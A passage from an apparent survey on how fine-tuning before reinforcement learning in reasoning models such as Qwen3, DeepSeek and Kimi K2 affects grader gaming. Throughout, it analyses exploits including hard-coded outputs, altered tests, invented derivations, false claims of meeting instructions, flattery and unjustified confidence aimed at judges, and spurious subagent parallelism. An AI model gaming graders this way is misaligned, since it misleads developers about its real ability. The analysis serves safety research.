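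Removing easy questions also has a cost. Suppose a teacher model solves a problem honestly with probability $s$ and passes the check through an exploit with probability $e$. Among its passing responses, the share of exploits is

$$\frac{e}{s+e}$$

If $e$ is 0.5% and $s$ is 60%, exploits make up 0.8% of the passing responses. If $s$ falls to 2%, that share rises to 20%. These rates are illustrative, but they show how a dataset of hard problems can contain far more cheating than the teacher's average behaviour suggests.

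### Filters on responses

The Qwen team used QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, as the teacher and sampled several of its responses to each remaining question. Where QwQ-32B consistently failed, human annotators assessed the accuracy of its responses. This would help find questions with a faulty reference answer, but a successful exploit would not prompt a review because it counts as a pass.

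For questions that QwQ-32B answered correctly at least once, Qwen removed six kinds of response:

| Removed response | Gaming the filter would catch | Gaming it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | Exploits that failed | Exploits that worked, such as hard-coded outputs or an altered test |
| Substantial repetition | Padding that makes a response look thorough | Short, tidy exploits |
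| Clear guesswork without adequate reasoning | A bare guess at option C | A guess with an invented derivation |
| Thinking that contradicts the summary | A plan to hard-code outputs, followed by a summary that claims a general method | Cheating that both parts describe openly, or that neither mentions |
| Mixed languages or shifts in style | Very little | Nearly all gaming |
| Suspected overlap with validation questions | Memorised answers that would inflate Qwen's own evaluation | Exploits of the training grader |

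A model writing a plain-text solution normally can't alter tests because it lacks access to the test file. For Qwen3's cold start, hard-coded outputs are a more realistic risk than altered tests, although hidden tests make hard-coding difficult too. Agents that work in a full software environment can often edit files, and several later pipelines train on recordings of such agents.

The guesswork filter could also make the remaining guesses harder to spot. Suppose the teacher guesses the right answer to 20 questions, and the guessing is obvious in 12 of its responses. The filter removes those 12 and keeps the eight with plausible derivations. The student then trains on fewer guesses, but all of them look like reasoning. The consistency check has a similar weakness, since it removes cheating that appears in the chain of thought but not in the summary, and misses cheating that appears in neither.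 To catch these cases, someone would have to check the derivation step by step or run the program on new inputs.

### A small cold start and a short RL stage

The Qwen team trained on a selected subset of the filtered data. They wanted to teach basic reasoning patterns without emphasizing immediate performance, so that the model could still improve during RL. They recommend keeping the number of examples and training steps to a minimum. A smaller dataset gives the model fewer chances to learn a bad habit, although Khalifa and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* shows why the share of cheating examples matters as well as their number.

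For reasoning RL, Qwen collected 3,995 pairs of a question and a verifier, which is the rule or test suite that checks the answer. The questions had to be new to the model, learnable for the cold-start model, as challenging as possible, and spread across many subfields. New questions prevent the model from reciting solutions it saw during SFT. Requiring learnability should remove questions on which every rollout fails. But if Qwen measured learnability by how often responses passed the verifier, a question that the model could pass only by cheating would also look learnable. Difficult questions would then reinforce cheating more strongly, because GRPO gives a large advantage to a rare pass.

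The RL stage lasted only 170 steps, during which Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on AIME'24 rose from 70.1 to 85.1, equivalent to four or five more problems out of 30. The Qwen team reports that training reward and validation performance improved together, without manual adjustments during the run. This is decent evidence that the rewards reflected real mathematical skill. It is weaker evidence for code, where a program can pass its tests without being correct.

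The starting model also matters more in a short run. One pass through the 3,995 questions, with 16 rollouts each, would produce 63,920 rollouts. At the illustrative rates used earlier, an exploit found in 0.01% of rollouts would appear about six times, and one found in 1.2% would appear about 767 times. Qwen used many rollouts per question and may have repeated questions, so the true totals were probably higher. Still, R1-Zero's much longer run gave rare exploits many more chances to appear without SFT.

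### Habits from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning

Developers usually train dedicated reasoning models such as QwQ-32B with outcome RL. If the Qwen team did so here, QwQ-32B could have learned an exploit from a flawed checker, and it would then use that exploit in some of the responses it wrote for the student. Responses that reached the expected result would pass the filter, and the student would start its own RL having already learned the exploit.

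Rejection sampling is a particularly weak safeguard in this case because outcome RL has already removed many of the teacher's errors that a result check can detect. The remaining errors are more likely to be ones it misses. If the student has a different checker, a general habit, such as inferring the answer from how the question is phrased, would transfer more easily than an exploit specific to the teacher's checker, which would be of little use.

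Outside the Qwen team, *HaPRL* (2026) offers some evidence that SFT passes unwanted habits from its training data to the model. To prepare a cold start for an agent that searches for information in images, *HaPRL* began with 7,267 recorded runs and kept the 6,757 that had at most six turns. It then removed another 700 that consisted largely of repeated sentences or of phrases for recovering from a mistake. The paper reports that both patterns survive SFT and reappear as endless loops when the model writes its own rollouts. Models with lower SFT loss often looped, so *HaPRL* chose its starting model by inspecting rollouts on 20 held-out prompts. Looping is a fault, not a way of exploiting the grader, but the finding suggests that developers should inspect a cold-start model's behaviour as well as its loss.

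Qwen3's pipeline uses responses from an RL-trained model as SFT data. For the thinking examples in the fusion stage, Qwen had the model from the reasoning RL stage answer the cold-start questions again and chose among the responses by rejection sampling. The team did this to keep the extra SFT from damaging the model's reasoning. It would preserve an exploit learned during RL just as well, if the exploit passed the check used in rejection sampling.

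Qwen distilled the six smaller Qwen3 models from the flagships instead of putting them through the four stages. It first trained them on the larger models' responses in both modes. The smaller models then generated their own responses, and Qwen trained them to bring their probabilities for each token closer to a larger model's. Qwen reports that this gave better results than RL with about a tenth of the GPU-hours. Researchers who start a gaming experiment from one of these models are therefore using a model already influenced by a larger model's RL.

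### Qwen3's graders in the general stage

General RL covered instruction following, format, open-ended requests, tool use and specialised tasks such as answering from retrieved documents. Qwen used three kinds of reward:

- **Rules** checked instructions and formats, such as whether the model switched modes when a user asked it to.
- **A judge with a reference answer** scored responses that a rule might wrongly reject. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had earlier filtered the cold-start questions, did this job.
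- **A reward model without a reference answer**, trained on human preferences, scored a wider range of requests. Qwen used it to make the model more helpful and engaging.

The team states that well-designed rule-based rewards can judge correctness with high precision, "preventing issues like reward hacking". This is reasonable for a rule that compares two numbers, but the claim depends heavily on how well the rules are designed. Thaman describes an empty model file from R1-Zero that passed a set of automated checks.

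Qwen argues that a judge with a reference answer avoids false negatives, where a strict rule rejects a good answer. Gaming depends on false positives, where the grader accepts a bad answer. The preference reward model is more exposed to false positives because it has no reference answer to compare with and is partly meant to make answers engaging. Before this stage, the model being trained had already been through two rounds of SFT, which could influence how it presents an answer. Qwen's account does not separate the effect of that earlier training from the effect of the reward model.

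### How other developers prepared their models

Other developers of reasoning models describe similar stages with different safeguards. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) covers a 7-billion-parameter model from Huawei, and *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) covers a 560-billion-parameter model from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) covers CompassMax-V3-Thinking, from the online retailer Shopee. Later reports include *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

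| Model | Source of reasoning data | Filters | Stated reason | Later graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Embedded* | Tens of thousands of examples from prompted models working together | Question type, verifiability and difficulty; human review of responses | Stable RL and faster convergence | Rules and a model verifier for mathematics; code tests; preference reward model |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | Mainly Meituan's own chat model; also formal proofs and tool-use recordings | Unanswerable or easy questions; doubtful reference answers; correctness of responses | Stronger reasoning and a good foundation for RL | Generative reward model for science and mathematics; code tests; reward model for open-ended tasks |
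| CompassMax-V3-Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update of R1 | Duplicates, overlap with test sets, harmful content | Faster convergence and better generalisation | Mathematics, code and instruction checks; tool-call scores; generative reward model |
| *GLM-5* | Rejection sampling, expert models trained by RL, and agents in software environments | Difficulty for the previous model; correctness; masking of erroneous steps | Thinking modes, deeper reasoning and better agent skills | Judge models and task-specific evaluators; rules and two kinds of reward model |
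| *DeepSeek-V4* | Separate fine-tuning for each specialist; the training overview does not give the source | Not given in the overview | Preparation of specialists for different domains | Rules, tests and the model itself, guided by rubrics |

Huawei links filtering to gaming most directly. It used a language model to label each prompt by question type, difficulty, and whether a rule could verify the answer, then removed unsuitable prompts, partly to reduce reward hacking. This should help with questions whose answers are easy to guess, but the filtering happens before any response exists, so it cannot find an exploit in the demonstrated reasoning.

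Two other choices in Huawei's pipeline could work against that filter. In an earlier round of fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs, Huawei kept only the shortest correct reasoning from several samples, to save tokens. A lucky guess or a hard-coded answer is often shorter than a genuine derivation, so this rule may favour the responses a developer would want to remove. Huawei's code grader also gave partial credit. Under one scheme, a program scored −0.8 if it had a syntax error, −0.5 if it failed every test, 0.1 if it passed some tests, and 1.0 if it was fully correct. A program that handles only the simplest cases can therefore score higher than a genuine attempt that fails every test.

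Meituan paid more attention to the checker when choosing questions. It required coding problems to have at least five unit tests, and it used disagreement among several model responses to find wrong reference answers. For RL on science and mathematics, it left out multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which are the easiest to guess. It also kept only questions with a balance of right and wrong answers from the fine-tuned model, which makes it less likely that the only passing rollout is an exploit.

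Some of Meituan's reasoning examples have a different problem. Meituan built its first set of formal proofs with existing theorem-proving tools, then had a model write a "thinking process" for each finished proof. The proofs are sound because the proof language Lean checks them mechanically, but the written reasoning doesn't record how they were found. A model that learns from many such examples may learn to write convincing reasoning for an answer it obtained in some other way.

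Meituan's *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* mentions avoiding reward hacking as one purpose of its efficient training methods. Most of these methods concern stability, such as limiting how old the sampled data can be. The method most clearly connected to gaming was to exclude rollouts with grading problems, such as a code sandbox error, so that a program could not earn a reward by breaking the grader.

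### How well developers measured their graders

Meituan compared three graders on answers that people had labelled. A rule-based grader was right 80.9% of the time, a model that gave a direct verdict 94.0%, and a model that reasoned first 98.8%. The rule-based grader probably rejected many correct answers written in an unexpected form, since Meituan gives equivalent algebraic expressions as an example of what its model can handle. Accuracy alone does not show how many wrong answers each grader accepts, which is what matters for gaming.

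Huawei reports a precision of about 95% for its model-based mathematics verifier. If precision has its usual meaning, roughly 5% of the answers that the verifier accepts are wrong. Huawei combines the verifier with rules, so the error rate of the whole system may be lower. A test on ordinary answers can still underestimate the problem, because RL reinforces whatever passes, and wrong answers that pass can become more common during training than they were in the test.

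Shopee's filters before RL are the weakest of the five pipelines that give details. It lists filters for duplicates, test questions and harmful material, but no check that R1-0528's answers were correct. Wrong but persuasive reasoning could enter the cold-start data alongside any exploits. Shopee also built its generative reward model from a small Qwen3 model that had learned from the same version of R1. If this makes the reward model favor R1's writing style, the cold start would move the student toward that style.

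Shopee's scoring rule limits how much reward such a preference can add. Where a reference answer exists, the reward model compares the response with it and labels the response "better", "similar" or "worse". "Better" and "similar" both earn 1 and "worse" earns 0, so a response already judged as good as the reference gains nothing from further polish. A conventional reward model has no such ceiling, so a response can keep earning more reward by adding any feature that raises its score.

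### Cold starts in 2026

SFT before RL is still standard in 2026. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the combination the dominant recipe for reasoning models. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek describes its pipeline as the standard sequence of SFT, RL and distillation, and attributes nearly all of its gains to better data and training environments.

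The supervised stage has changed in size and purpose. Z.ai used one large SFT stage for GLM-5 that covered conversation, reasoning, coding and agents, whereas Qwen gave its model only minimal training in reasoning patterns. Developers also introduce reasoning data earlier. Meituan added it in a stage between pretraining and SFT, and Qwen increased the proportion of reasoning and synthetic data in the second of its three pretraining stages. A model trains on this data even if it skips the cold start.

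The term "cold start" now also covers small adjustments to finished models. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) uses it for a stage that teaches Qwen3-8B the formats that software and research agents use. The authors sampled 1,000 tasks, had the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attempt them, and kept the runs that passed a verifier. Qwen3-8B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, rose from 8.6% to 11.2%. They trained the newer Qwen3.5-9B directly from the released model, without a cold start.

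Z.ai's treatment of mistakes in agent recordings is a useful addition to the older filters. It kept erroneous steps in the text but excluded them from the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in an erroneous step and 1 elsewhere. The mistake stays in the context, so the model learns the correction that follows, but training does not directly make the mistake more likely. The same masking could keep the model from directly learning a recorded exploit, if someone first labels that step as an error. But when an agent edits a test and then passes it, no failure draws attention to the edit.

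For GLM-5's RL training in mathematics and science, Z.ai concentrated on problems that the previous model, GLM-4.7, solved rarely or never but that stronger models could solve. The stronger models' success makes it likely that an honest solution exists, but GLM-5 may be unable to find it at first. Any exploit it found during that period would earn reward while few honest solutions did.

DeepSeek has changed its final stage more than its first. For V4, it fine-tuned a separate specialist for each domain and trained it with GRPO. Instead of following this with RL on a mixture of tasks, it trained one student to imitate more than ten specialists:

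$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

The student $\pi_\theta$ generates its own responses, and the loss measures how far its token probabilities are from those of each specialist $\pi_{E_i}$, with weight $w_i$. No grader scores this stage, so the student has no new grader to exploit, but it can inherit an exploit from a specialist. Suppose that at some point in a response, a coding specialist begins a hard-coded answer with probability 0.5 and the student does so with probability 0.01. The loss raises the student's probability even if the student did not sample that token, whereas outcome RL could reinforce the hard-coded answer only after the student had sampled it.

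DeepSeek also dropped the kind of reward model it had seen exploited while developing R1. For tasks that rules cannot check, V4 evaluates responses itself using rubrics, and RL trains it to judge as well as to write. DeepSeek reports that this scoring is robust and needs little human annotation. But earlier fine-tuning can shape both the model's answers and its preferences as a judge, so it might miss flaws in its own answers.

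### Did anyone measure gaming before and after?

None of the developers in the table appears to have published a rate of grader gaming for the same model with and without a cold start. Their evidence mostly concerns their stated reasons for adding one. *InftyThink+* (2026) compares RL with and without a cold start, and its results support the claim about stability. With a cold start, reward rose steadily and scores on three mathematics benchmarks improved. *InftyThink+* concludes that the cold start was necessary to prevent training from collapsing in its setting. A steady rise in reward is good only if the reward tracks real performance, because an effective exploit can also produce one.

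Some developers look for gaming during RL. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system that analyses an agent's rollouts after SFT, identifies patterns of reward hacking, and uses them to improve the rewards and create new training tasks. A developer that also ran this analysis on rollouts from before SFT would have much of the missing comparison.

The closest result comes from *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), which studies agents that work through a command line. The experiments varied only the SFT data used before RL. After SFT on a narrow set of examples, RL improved the model's performance on tasks like those in training but reduced it on others. The model's outputs also became shorter, and according to the paper, recordings suggested that agents were ending tasks early. After SFT on a more diverse set, RL improved performance on the evaluation tasks, whether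 the grader gave partial credit or only a pass or fail.

According to the paper, diverse examples gave the model the skills to solve the training tasks, so it had less reason to take shortcuts. This matches the prediction that a cold start can reduce what a model gains from exploits by raising its honest success rate. The evidence for gaming is indirect. It consists of falling performance on new tasks, shorter outputs and a reading of the recordings, and narrow training can also cause poor performance on new tasks without any exploit. The experiment included another group trained without SFT, but the comparison of reward hacking is between two supervised starts, so it is clearer evidence for the effect of the choice of examples than for the effect of having a cold start.

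## Kimi k1.5 and Kimi K2: from a reasoning warm-up to a model that grades itself

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, the same month as DeepSeek-R1. Kimi K2 followed in July. Moonshot fine-tuned both models before RL. This stage taught k1.5 to check its own reasoning. For K2, it also taught the model to judge which of several answers is best, and K2 then graded its own answers during RL.

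### Two supervised stages in k1.5

*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of training: pretraining, ordinary SFT, SFT on long chains of thought, and RL. The ordinary SFT stage turned the base model into an assistant. It used about a million text examples, half of them general questions and answers, and another million that combined text with images.

For everyday requests, annotators wrote a first set of examples, and Moonshot trained a seed model on them. The seed model then wrote several responses to each new prompt, and annotators ranked the responses and improved the best one. For mathematics and code, Moonshot used rejection sampling, checking solutions with rules and reward models. So before k1.5 saw any of the long reasoning, it had learned from answers that people ranked highest and solutions that an automatic grader accepted. Ordinary assistant training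 gives a model some exposure to evaluators' preferences, even without a cold start.

The warm-up that followed was small. Moonshot prompted a model to write long reasoning and kept the examples whose answers it could verify. The examples were meant to teach planning (laying out the steps before taking them), evaluation (critically assessing intermediate steps), reflection (reconsidering the approach) and exploration (trying alternatives).

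Evaluation here means checking whether a step is correct. A model could use the same habit to predict whether a checker will accept its answer, and outcome RL would reward both uses equally whenever the checker is accurate. Nothing in k1.5's results indicates that this happened. The model can also learn little about its checker from a written mathematics problem.

Du and colleagues wanted RL to preserve these habits, so they left out a value network, which estimates partway through a solution how likely it is to succeed. They wanted the model to learn from trial and error, and a value network would penalise a wrong step even if the model later noticed the mistake and recovered. But without one, the reward doesn't distinguish between a derivation that recovered from an error and one that reached the right answer by luck, which makes the choice of questions more important.

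### Removing questions that are easy to guess

Moonshot said it filtered its RL questions partly to prevent reward hacking. Some hard problems have simple answers, so a model can get them right with faulty reasoning. Moonshot excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. For each remaining question, it asked a model to guess the answer without any chain of thought, and removed the question if any of eight guesses was correct. Du and colleagues report that eight attempts were enough to remove most of the easily guessed questions.

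If a model guesses correctly with probability $g$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of removal is $1-(1-g)^8$:

| Chance that one guess is correct | Chance that the filter removes the question |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 33.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 25% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

The test is much stricter than one based on a single attempt. In practice, a model's guesses are not independent because it tends to repeat the same answer, so the true removal rates are probably lower for many questions.

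The filter can't catch shortcuts that require some reasoning. Suppose a competition problem asks for a quantity at $n = 2025$. A model might work out the first four cases, spot a pattern and extend it without proving anything. A blind guess would almost certainly fail, so the question stays in, and RL then rewards the unproved extrapolation. The filter also discards questions that the model can solve honestly without writing out its reasoning.

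Moonshot built the warm-up from the same filtered questions, so the filter also reduced the number of lucky guesses in the demonstrations. Reusing questions this way can let a model repeat solutions it saw during SFT, and Qwen avoided it.

Moonshot's sampling method worked against the filter. During RL, Moonshot drew questions with a probability proportional to $1 - s$, where $s$ is the model's current success rate on the question, so a question with a 5% success rate came up 1.9 times as often as one with a 50% rate. This makes sense for practising weak areas, but it concentrates training on questions where a larger share of the passing answers are likely to be flukes. Moonshot also started with easier questions and moved to harder ones, which gave the model time to learn honest methods first.

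### How accurate k1.5's graders were

Many of the programming problems came without test cases, so Moonshot generated its own. It produced 50 tests per problem and ran ten submissions known to be correct on them. It kept a test if at least seven submissions agreed on the output, and kept the problem if at least nine passed all the remaining tests. From a sample of 1,000 contest problems, 323 entered the training set. This procedure checks that the tests accept correct programs but not that they reject wrong ones, which matters more for gaming. DeepSeek's procedure for R1 checked the latter by selecting tests that exposed flaws in known wrong submissions.

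For mathematics, Moonshot trained two reward models, each on about 800,000 examples. Both compared a response with a reference answer, so they scored correctness rather than appeal. The first output a single score and was about 84.4% accurate in Moonshot's manual spot checks. The second wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and reached 98.5%. Moonshot used the second one in RL.

Even the better figure leaves room for gaming on hard questions. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 1.5% of wrong ones. About 1% of the accepted answers are wrong if the model solves a question 60% of the time, but about 42% are wrong if it solves the question only 2% of the time. The 1.5% is illustrative, because Moonshot's overall accuracy figure doesn't separate wrongly accepted answers from wrongly rejected ones.

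Du and colleagues ran controlled comparisons of model size and context length, penalties for wrong answers, and question order. They neither trained a version without the warm-up nor measured gaming. Their results show that the whole pipeline produced a strong reasoning model, but not how much the warm-up contributed or whether it changed the model's response to a flawed grader.

### What K2 learned from before reinforcement learning

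Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot released it as a non-thinking model, without a long chain of thought, so its supervised stage is not strictly a cold start, though it also comes before RL. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), k1.5 and Moonshot's in-house specialist models generated candidate responses for this stage, and language models or people judged and filtered them. Any habits k1.5 acquired during its own RL could reach K2 through these responses.

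Moonshot also built a large set of examples to teach K2 to use tools:

1. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones.
2. It created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools.
3. It wrote tasks for each agent, with a rubric that listed the criteria for success, the expected pattern of tool use and points to check along the way.
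4. Simulated users talked to the agents, while a simulator carried out the tool calls and kept track of their effects.
5. A language-model judge compared each recorded run with the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful runs.

This produced tens of thousands of examples. For coding, Moonshot added real environments that ran the agent's code and its tests.

The rubrics offer some protection against gaming, because an agent that claims to have booked a flight should also have made the necessary tool calls. Still, K2 learned only from runs that a language model judged successful. *Kimi K2* reports no error rate for that judge, so we don't know what share of the runs it accepted had failed the task. Training on these runs also differs from teaching K2 to judge, since an agent can imitate a successful run without knowing why the judge accepted it.

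### Checks on false claims of success

K2's RL combined open-ended requests with tasks whose results could be checked. For mathematics, science and logic, Moonshot measured how often the fine-tuned model could solve each problem and left out the very easy and very hard ones. Like Meituan's filter, this should limit the reward for lone exploits.

Moonshot's most direct defence against gaming is for instructions with several constraints. A program checked measurable requirements such as length, and a language model judged the rest. Moonshot also added what it calls a hack-check layer to look for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. For example, if a response says "I have kept every paragraph under 50 words", a language model judge may accept the claim without counting the words. *Kimi K2* does not report how often the layer found such claims, or whether they became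 rarer during training.

K2 may have already seen some of the tests used to grade its code. To improve the tests for competition problems, Moonshot retrieved human-written unit tests from K2's pretraining data. If K2 remembered the expected outputs, it could write a program that returns them without solving the general problem. It is not known whether K2 ever did this.

### How K2 grades itself

Creative writing and many open questions have no reference answer, so Moonshot used a "self-critique rubric reward" for them. K2 first acts as the actor and writes several responses to a request. It then acts as the critic, comparing the responses in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranking them. RL uses those judgments as the reward.

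K2 learned to judge during supervised fine-tuning, when Moonshot used a mix of public and in-house preference datasets to "initialize its critic capability", according to *Kimi K2*. Among the pipelines covered so far, this is the clearest case of training before RL that teaches a model what a grader values. R1's user-centred reasoning only encouraged the model to consider what somebody might want. *Kimi K2* doesn't give the amount of preference data or describe its format.

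The supervised stage affects K2's rewards as well as its answers. Some rubrics are mandatory, but K2 can weigh the others against what Moonshot calls its "internal priors". A preference learned during SFT can therefore influence a ranking even when no rubric covers it.

Moonshot tries to keep the critic accurate by continuing to train it during RL. It checks K2's responses to problems with verifiable answers and uses the results to update the critic, intending better judgment on mathematics and code to carry over to tasks that can't be checked this way. This should help with factual and logical errors, but it's less clear why learning to judge solutions to equations would make a critic better at judging a poem. The method also depends on sound checks, because if a hard-coded program passes its tests, the update could teach the critic to prefer such programs.

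K2's algorithm treats small differences in score more gently than GRPO does. For $K$ responses to the same request, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i - \bar r - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is a response's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the responses, and $\tau$ controls how far each update may move the model. At the start of an update the logarithm is zero, so the weight on each response's gradient is proportional to $r_i - \bar r$. If 15 responses score 1 and one scores 0.99, this difference is about −0.009 for the lower-scoring response, whereas GRPO would give it an advantage of −3.87.

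How much this helps depends on how Moonshot turns a ranking into rewards, which *Kimi K2* doesn't explain. If rewards depended only on rank, the reward gap between the top and bottom responses would always be the same, even when the two were almost equally good. Training would then keep pushing K2 towards whatever separated them, including superficial features.

The loss compares the model with a recent version of itself, so it limits the size of each step but doesn't hold K2 near its supervised starting point. Moonshot did that separately by continuing to train K2 on selected high-quality examples during RL, to prevent forgetting. If those examples contain a habit that the critic scores highly, this training continues to reinforce it.

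### Rubrics against praise and self-justification

Moonshot gave the critic three core rubrics. They favour clear and relevant answers, natural and engaging conversation, and an objective tone without flattery or comments about the request itself. It also wrote two prescriptive rubrics "that aim to eliminate reward hacking":

- **Initial praise:** a response must not begin by complimenting the user or the question.
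- **Explicit justification:** a response must not explain why it is good or how it fulfilled the request.

These rules address two ways of raising a score without improving the answer. A compliment can make a reader more favourable, and a closing sentence about the response's thoroughness can supply part of the judge's assessment. Moonshot probably included the rules because it had seen such text win comparisons, although *Kimi K2* gives no examples or frequencies. Moonshot also cut off and penalised responses that exceeded a token budget set for the type of task, so K2 could not keep raising its score by writing more.

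*Kimi K2* acknowledges that the rubrics may favour responses that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. This is partly because the rules penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", which critics may treat as uninformative. The rules also reward a single clear recommendation where a cautious answer with several perspectives would sometimes be better. K2 may therefore overstate its certainty at times, and Moonshot suggests that later versions could handle uncertainty with more nuance.

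Neither of the two published rules mentions the ban on hedging. Moonshot may have used further rules, or the critic may have applied the ban on self-justification to any remark by K2 about its own answer. In either case, K2 now loses points for opening with a compliment but may gain them by sounding more confident than is justified.

Moonshot partly offsets this with another grader, a judge model trained to check responses sentence by sentence for factual claims that the supplied material doesn't support. This should discourage K2 from confidently making up facts when it works from documents. It helps less when a user asks which career to choose, because there may be no document to check the advice against.

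### Does learning to grade teach a model to write for the grader?

A model that can grade answers does not necessarily write its own to suit the grader. As the critic, K2 reads a request, the competing answers and the rubrics, but as the actor it presumably reads only the request. It could have learned that an opening compliment loses points and still open with one if nothing in the request prompts it to use what it learned.

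The SFT loss is a more technical reason for caution. In a typical judging example, the request and both answers form the prompt $x$, and the verdict is the output $y$. The loss covers only $y$, so training raises the probability of the verdict given the prompt but doesn't directly raise the probability of writing the better answer. If K2's preference data had this form, it taught K2 to recognise preferred answers, and any effect on K2's own writing came indirectly through the shared parameters.

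RL then rewards whatever the critic ranks highly. A model that had never learned to judge would also move towards those answers, since it would receive the same rewards for them. So if K2's answers fit its rubrics, that would show only that the training worked, not that K2 was aiming at the grader.

Training in judgment could still matter. K2's answers might suit the critic from the first steps of RL, because the same parameters encode its preferences both as a writer and as a critic. K2 might also miss its own mistakes. If it has learned a false claim about history, it may write that claim as the actor and then approve it as the critic. The claim would earn a reward without any attempt to deceive, whereas a separate grader with different knowledge might have caught it.

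To game the critic more deliberately, K2 would have to predict the critic's ranking while writing and choose its words accordingly. A non-thinking model has little room to do that in text before it answers, though it could do something similar internally. A reasoning model trained to judge could do it in its chain of thought.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by fine-tuning two copies of a model, one with preference-judging examples and one without, and then training both against the same fixed critic. If the copy trained to judge gained critic score faster but people rated its answers no higher than the other copy's, that would be good evidence that it was using its knowledge of grading to game the critic. Researchers could then use the belief-swapping method of Højmark and colleagues to test whether the model was acting on what it thought the grader preferred. Moonshot reports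 no comparison of K2 with and without judge training.

### What K2's results show about its appeal

Moonshot tested the finished K2 on Arena Hard 2.0, in which a language model compares answers. K2 won 85.0% of comparisons on creative writing, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next best of the seven models Moonshot listed, won 72.8%. On difficult general requests, K2 won 54.5%, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 59.7%.

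K2's advantage was largest on creative writing, one of the tasks for which Moonshot introduced the self-critique reward. The reward may have made K2 a better writer, or it may have trained it to satisfy preferences that language-model judges share. The other six models also differ from K2 in data and size, not only in their graders, and those differences could also explain the result.

People also liked K2, which ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena on July 17, 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind votes. In Moonshot's own test on Chinese requests, K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o and tied 17.6%. The Arena votes make it unlikely that K2 appealed only to language models. But unjustified confidence can also sway human voters, so the votes can't rule out the side effect that Moonshot describes.

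To measure that side effect, Moonshot would need to compare K2's stated confidence with its accuracy before and after RL. *Kimi K2* doesn't report that comparison or any general ratings for the model after SFT but before RL. It also doesn't report how often the critic agreed with people, or how often K2 flattered users before and after Moonshot added the rubrics.

### Later Kimi models

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that works with images as well as text. Moonshot went back to a checkpoint from near the end of K2's pretraining and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens before a new round of SFT and RL. K2.5 therefore didn't inherit the weights of the K2 that had learned to grade itself. But its SFT data included responses from K2, a reasoning version called K2 Thinking, and in-house specialists, so K2.5 could still have learned a style that K2's critic had rewarded.

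Moonshot also faced a cold-start problem with images. The pretrained model did not use tools on images by itself, so RL had little useful behaviour to reinforce. Fine-tuning on text alone was enough to get the model using tools, and it learned to handle images by writing code. In preliminary experiments, adding visual examples gave much worse results on visual tasks, possibly because Moonshot lacked good visual data, by its own account. After the text-only stage, the model sometimes ignored the image, so Moonshot trained it on questions that require the image, including science problems filtered to meet that requirement. Like k1.5's guessing test, this filtering removes questions that a model can answer without doing the intended work.

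K2.5's graders cover more than K2's, with Moonshot using generative reward models (language models that evaluate a response) for coding and search agents as well as for conversation. They assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and how an agent's output looks, and they add to the reward from verifiable results. So two programs that both pass their tests can receive different rewards, and training can continue to favour the more appealing one. To reduce reward hacking, Moonshot uses several rubrics suited to different tasks, so that a trick that works under one may fail under another. *Kimi K2.5* doesn't report how well this works.

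Moonshot is more specific about an exploit in the training of K2.5 to divide work among subagents, which are copies of a model that handle parts of a task in parallel. The reward had three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the main agent for creating subagents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. With that term alone, the agent could earn reward by creating many subagents without dividing the task usefully, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism" and classes as reward hacking. The term $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks, but an agent could still earn it with trivial ones. Moonshot therefore reduced both weights to zero over training, leaving only $r_{\text{perf}}$, the reward for the overall result. The reward itself created the incentive for spurious parallelism,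 so the exploit could arise whatever the supervised examples contained.

Moonshot also found that RL can remove reasoning habits that have become wasteful. It trained K2 Thinking by alternating between phases with and without a token limit, applying the limit only to problems the model already solved often enough. Outputs became 25–30% shorter on average with little effect on performance, and repeated verification became much less common. k1.5's warm-up was meant to teach the model to check its work, among other habits, and this result suggests that even useful habits fade during RL if the reward stops supporting them.

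Moonshot increased the scale again with its next model, K3, whose technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) summarises. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes Moonshot's case for training larger models on more data while also using more computation for RL and long agent tasks. More RL gives a model more opportunities to find rare exploits.

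## Reinforcement learning without a cold start

No developer has provided a direct comparison, so the next best evidence on gaming comes from models that went into RL without a cold start. If RL on a base model produces exploits, a cold start isn't necessary for gaming. But many base models already show some assistant-like behavior before RL, which weakens the comparison.

### DeepSeek's case against fine-tuning first

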